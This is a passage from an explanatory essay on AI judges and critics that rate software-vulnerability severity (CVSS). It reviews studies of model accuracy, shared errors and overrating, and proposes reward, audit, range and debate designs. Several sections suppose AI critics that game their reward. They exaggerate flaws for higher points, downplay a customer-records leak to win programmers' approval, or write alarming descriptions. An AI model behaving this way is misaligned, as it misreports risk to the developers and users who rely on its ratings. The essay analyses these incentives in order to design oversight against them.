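| Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score* | The public CVE List | 79.0% of individual CVSS answers | 57.4% for always giving the commonest answer |
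| Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* | NIST's analysts | 69.9% of severity bands | 67.1% for a much simpler word-counting program |
| Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead* | The vendor and the person who reported the flaw, by agreement | 49.6% of severity bands without extra training | 39.2% for always answering "medium" |

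None of the three studies measured how much independent experts agree on the same vulnerabilities. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that NIST's analysts disagree about the correct answers, and Feng and colleagues write that without such a measurement they can't separate a model's errors from unavoidable disagreement.

The small model that Dixit and colleagues trained matched all eight of NIST's answers for 48.8% of the vulnerabilities. In Miranda and colleagues' data, the CNAs matched all of the NVD's answers only about 34% of the time, though many of them made the affected software. The two studies cover different vulnerabilities, and the CNAs weren't trying to predict NIST's answers. But someone who treated the NVD's answers as correct could easily conclude that a small model given a short description assesses a product's vulnerabilities better than the company that built it.

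A model trained this way may have learned one organisation's habits. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared the NVD's answers with those of 266 CNAs. For 194 of them, the median vulnerability had at least one answer that differed from the NVD's. Models trained on one source's labels didn't reliably work on another's, and accuracy could drop by 40%. They suggest that such models may be learning an organisation's "risk appetite" instead of severity.

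Zhang and colleagues also found that organisations gave different ratings to vulnerabilities they had described in identical words. Microsoft, for example, used the same description for vulnerabilities it rated "critical" and "medium". The vulnerabilities may have differed, but a judge that sees only the description can't tell them apart. Reading the code instead would give the judge different information. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and Gourley (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, predicted CVSS scores from snippets of vulnerable code and found that a medium-sized model a company can run itself came close to the best cloud service. But a snippet doesn't show who can reach the code once a company has installed it.

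#### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking several models may be a poor substitute for asking several experts, because models can make the same mistakes. In Jafarikhah and colleagues' study, all six models gave the wrong answer about availability for 28.7% of the vulnerabilities. If they had made mistakes independently, at the rates the study reports, all six would have been wrong for only about 0.4%. Combining their answers raised average accuracy by about one percentage point over GPT-5, the best single model.

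The models may share blind spots, the descriptions may leave out something the labellers knew, or some labels may be wrong. In any of these cases, agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that a rating is correct. A model can also score too high by remembering the label. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers included each vulnerability's CVE number, because the models could recall the published answers. The main test therefore left the numbers out.

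#### Ratings that are too high

Dixit and colleagues' model rated 7,568 vulnerabilities critical, while NIST rated only 4,800 critical. NIST scored CVE-2024-0003 at 7.2, apparently because the phrase "administrative service" in the description suggested that an attacker would need high privileges. The description also mentioned a "malicious user", and the model scored the flaw 9.8, differing from NIST only on the question about privileges. The researchers think either reading is reasonable given how little the description says.

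Feng and colleagues tested models on 240 full reports from Huntr, a company that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as low. The researchers suggest that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high rating, while a low rating requires ruling out any worse attack, which a report rarely does.

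Most of the models in that test are old. The best untrained results came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the researchers tried the newer Claude Opus 5.5 on only four reports. The exact accuracy figures will soon be outdated. But newer models still can't find facts that a report leaves out, and a model that is good at imagining attacks may be more likely to imagine some that nobody has shown to work.

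### When the critic benefits from the rating

People who report flaws often earn more for severe ones, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate that these models did not have. In one Huntr report, an attacker could overwrite files, and the reporter added that this might allow the attacker to install a program to control the server. Under the agreed label, the flaw disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality high, apparently treating the possible next step as though it had happened.

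A reporter can influence the label as well as the judge. On Huntr, the vendor and the reporter agree on the severity, so Feng and colleagues warn that the resulting labels can reflect the report's account of the flaw. Training a judge on such labels could teach it to accept exaggeration.

AI critics can face the same incentive. Suppose a critic earns one point for each confirmed flaw it labelled minor and five for each it labelled serious. If the judge checks only whether the flaw exists, the critic does best by calling every flaw serious. The developer could ask an expert to audit some of the labels. If the expert thinks a flaw labelled serious is minor, the critic loses 15 points instead of earning five.

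When experts agree, auditing 20% of the labels is enough to keep a critic from gaining by exaggerating. But suppose 40% of experts would call a typical minor flaw serious, and 40% would call a typical serious flaw minor. An exaggerated label now passes 40% of audits, so the developer has to check at least a third of the labels to deter exaggeration. An honest "serious" label fails 40% of audits, so if the developer checks more than half of the labels, the critic gets more reward for calling a serious flaw minor.

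A critic may also understate flaws because its reward depends on the approval of the person it criticises. If programmers at the online pharmacy give the critic low ratings for alarming comments, it may learn to describe a leak of customer records as "something to tidy up later". The judge then reproduces the leak and confirms that the flaw is real, without checking how serious it is. The studies of CVSS prediction give much better evidence of ratings that are too high than of deliberate understatement, but they didn't test critics whose reward depended on approval.

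### Separate rewards for existence and severity

A developer could give the critic a fixed reward for each confirmed flaw and a separate reward for predicting how experts will rate its severity. Suppose that 20% of experts would call a flaw serious, and that the critic gets one point for the flaw minus the Brier loss on its forecast. Its expected score is 0.68 if it forecasts 20%, but −0.60 if it forecasts 100%. Understating the severity also lowers the expected score, though by less in this case, to 0.60 for a forecast of 0%.

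This arrangement rewards the critic for reporting trivia and avoiding disputed flaws, which may be the most important ones to report to a judge. A spelling mistake that all the experts call minor earns the full point, while a flaw that splits them 60/40 earns at most 0.52. The developer can correct for this by deducting only the loss beyond what the experts' disagreement makes unavoidable.

Training still has to encourage the critic to look for serious flaws. The developer could give the critic extra reward based on the share of experts who call the flaw serious, regardless of how serious the critic said it was. The experts should then read a neutral description of the flaw, because otherwise the critic could increase its reward by writing an alarming one.

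### Smaller questions that the judge can check

Another remedy is to ask the judge factual questions instead of asking for an overall rating, and have a program calculate the score from its answers. This removes arithmetic mistakes, which are common in small models. Before training, the model that Dixit and colleagues used gave a score that matched its own CVSS answers only 3.4% of the time. Calculating the severity band from those answers raised its accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%. However, the calculated scores were on average further from NIST's than the model's own scores were, because many of the answers were wrong.

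Feng and colleagues designed a form that separates what the attacker gains, what the demonstration showed, what the reporter claims might follow and what nobody has established. They tried it on a report about a website that let someone change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5 inferred from the original report that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. It scored the flaw 4.2 when given the completed form instead.

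Whether this was an improvement depends on the label. The form reduced the model's error from 2.6 points to 0.7 against the NVD score of 3.5, but increased it from 2.0 points to 3.9 against the Huntr label of 8.1. The wording of the form matters too. With an earlier version, which stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, the model scored the flaw 2.4.

Smaller questions make such differences easier to trace. For example, a developer can test whether the website lets an attacker with the new email address reset the password. But the form gives a dishonest reporter an obvious place to exaggerate, so someone has to check the entries against the demonstration. Even if every entry is correct, Marta and Jonas can disagree about how much a stolen account matters.

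### Pairs that experts put in the same order

A developer can avoid many disputes by scoring the judge only on pairs of flaws that experts rank the same way. In Mell and colleagues' study of the CVSS formula, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of pairs on average, so a developer using two typical experts would keep more than three-quarters of the pairs. Requiring all 12 experts to agree would leave fewer.

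With only a few experts, some of the remaining pairs will be ones they agreed on by chance. Three people choosing at random will all pick the same order a quarter of the time, while five will do so about 6% of the time. Asking some experts to rank the same pairs again would help show how much of the agreement is chance.

Some pairs of flaws, such as the pharmacy's Flaws A and C, have a clear order however experts weigh the harms. A developer can create training pairs like these from agreed probabilities, without deciding how bad a leak is compared with an outage.

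The main drawback is that the test leaves out the disputed cases. A judge that ranks 95% of the agreed pairs correctly may be no better than chance on the rest, or may always side with one group of experts. The developer should at least report how many pairs the test left out. Rankings also don't show how serious a flaw must be to count as "high" severity.

### Reporting a range

A judge could answer "medium to high" instead of choosing one band. To stop it from always naming every band, the developer could deduct one point for each band after the first and five points if an expert's rating falls outside the range. If experts split 60/40 between high and medium, answering only "high" loses two points on average, while naming both bands loses one. If they split 90/10, answering only "high" loses half a point on average, which is better than the one point lost by naming both. Under these penalties,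 adding a neighbouring band improves the judge's average score if more than 20% of experts would choose that band.

The judge can leave an input to a CVSS score undecided and calculate the score for each possible value. For example, if it can't tell what privileges an attacker needs to exploit CVE-2024-0003, the score could be anywhere from 7.2 to 9.8. Whoever receives the rating then knows which fact to look for, which they couldn't learn from a single score of 8.5.

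Too much caution makes a range useless. Feng and colleagues allowed models to mark CVSS answers as undetermined. Across four reports with 32 answers in total, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, marked 10 answers as undetermined when it read the original reports and 26 when it read the completed forms. A company that receives four ratings with 26 of the 32 answers missing will have to redo most of the work.

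### Sending disputed cases to someone else

A rating is worth escalating to a person when the uncertainty could change a decision. The pharmacy needs someone to choose between 7.2 (high) and 9.8 (critical) if only critical flaws justify waking the programmers at night, but not if it repairs high and critical flaws on the same day.

Disagreement between models is a warning sign that is easy to check, but it can miss many errors. Dixit and colleagues found that their model and the word-counting program both gave the wrong severity band for 24.2% of vulnerabilities. If both chose the same wrong band, comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

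Checking only the alarming ratings also misses flaws that the judge underrates. Dixit and colleagues advise checking any predicted score of 9.8 before moving the vulnerability to the front of the queue. That would already be a lot of work, because their model gave that score to 20% of the vulnerabilities, or roughly 7,300 in the test year. The check would still miss about 1,100 vulnerabilities that NIST had rated critical and the model had not. A person should therefore also review a random sample of the lower ratings, to have some chance of catching a critic that understates flaws.

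Who to ask depends on the dispute. If nobody knows whether an attacker needs a password, the maintainer can probably find out. But when people agree on the facts and disagree about customers' privacy, the maintainer has no special authority, and the pharmacy's managers or customers may be better placed to decide.

### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, one AI system could argue that a flaw is serious and another that it is minor, while a weaker judge decides. This should help if the judge is missing facts, because each side has a reason to mention whatever the other leaves out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* cites research in which judges answered questions about stories they had not read, and their answers were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

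*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* tested a simple form of debate with pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The model criticised each summary, and the summary whose best criticism had the lower helpfulness score won. Generating more criticisms improved the results, but asking the model whether a summary had a flaw always worked better. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over severe criticisms, and expected a model trained to predict severity to do better.

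The CriticGPT researchers gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. The model's critiques didn't significantly help them. By 2026, Elasky and colleagues had reported that debate did help weak judges on programming problems and puzzles.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so they can't show whether debate helps people resolve a dispute about values. A debate between systems representing Marta and Jonas might usefully reveal that Marta had left out the harm to customers. But if the systems then argue about whether a leak is twice or 50 times as bad as an outage, the judge may choose the better speaker. Running the debate again with the systems on opposite sides would help detect this, because a system that wins both times is probably winning through skill.

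Agreement after a debate wouldn't show that the judges had found the right values either. Several groups could each watch a debate about the pharmacy's flaws and confidently settle on different rankings, much as each recreated NIH panel settled on its own standard.

A more informative experiment would ask the judges separately how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, both before and after the debate. If the debate supplies useful facts, their probabilities should move closer to the results of later tests. If their opinions about privacy also change, the researchers could check whether the judges had learned something about the harm to customers or had only been swayed by a moving speech. Until someone does this, the pharmacy would be safer using debate to establish what an attacker can do and deciding for itself how much a leak matters.
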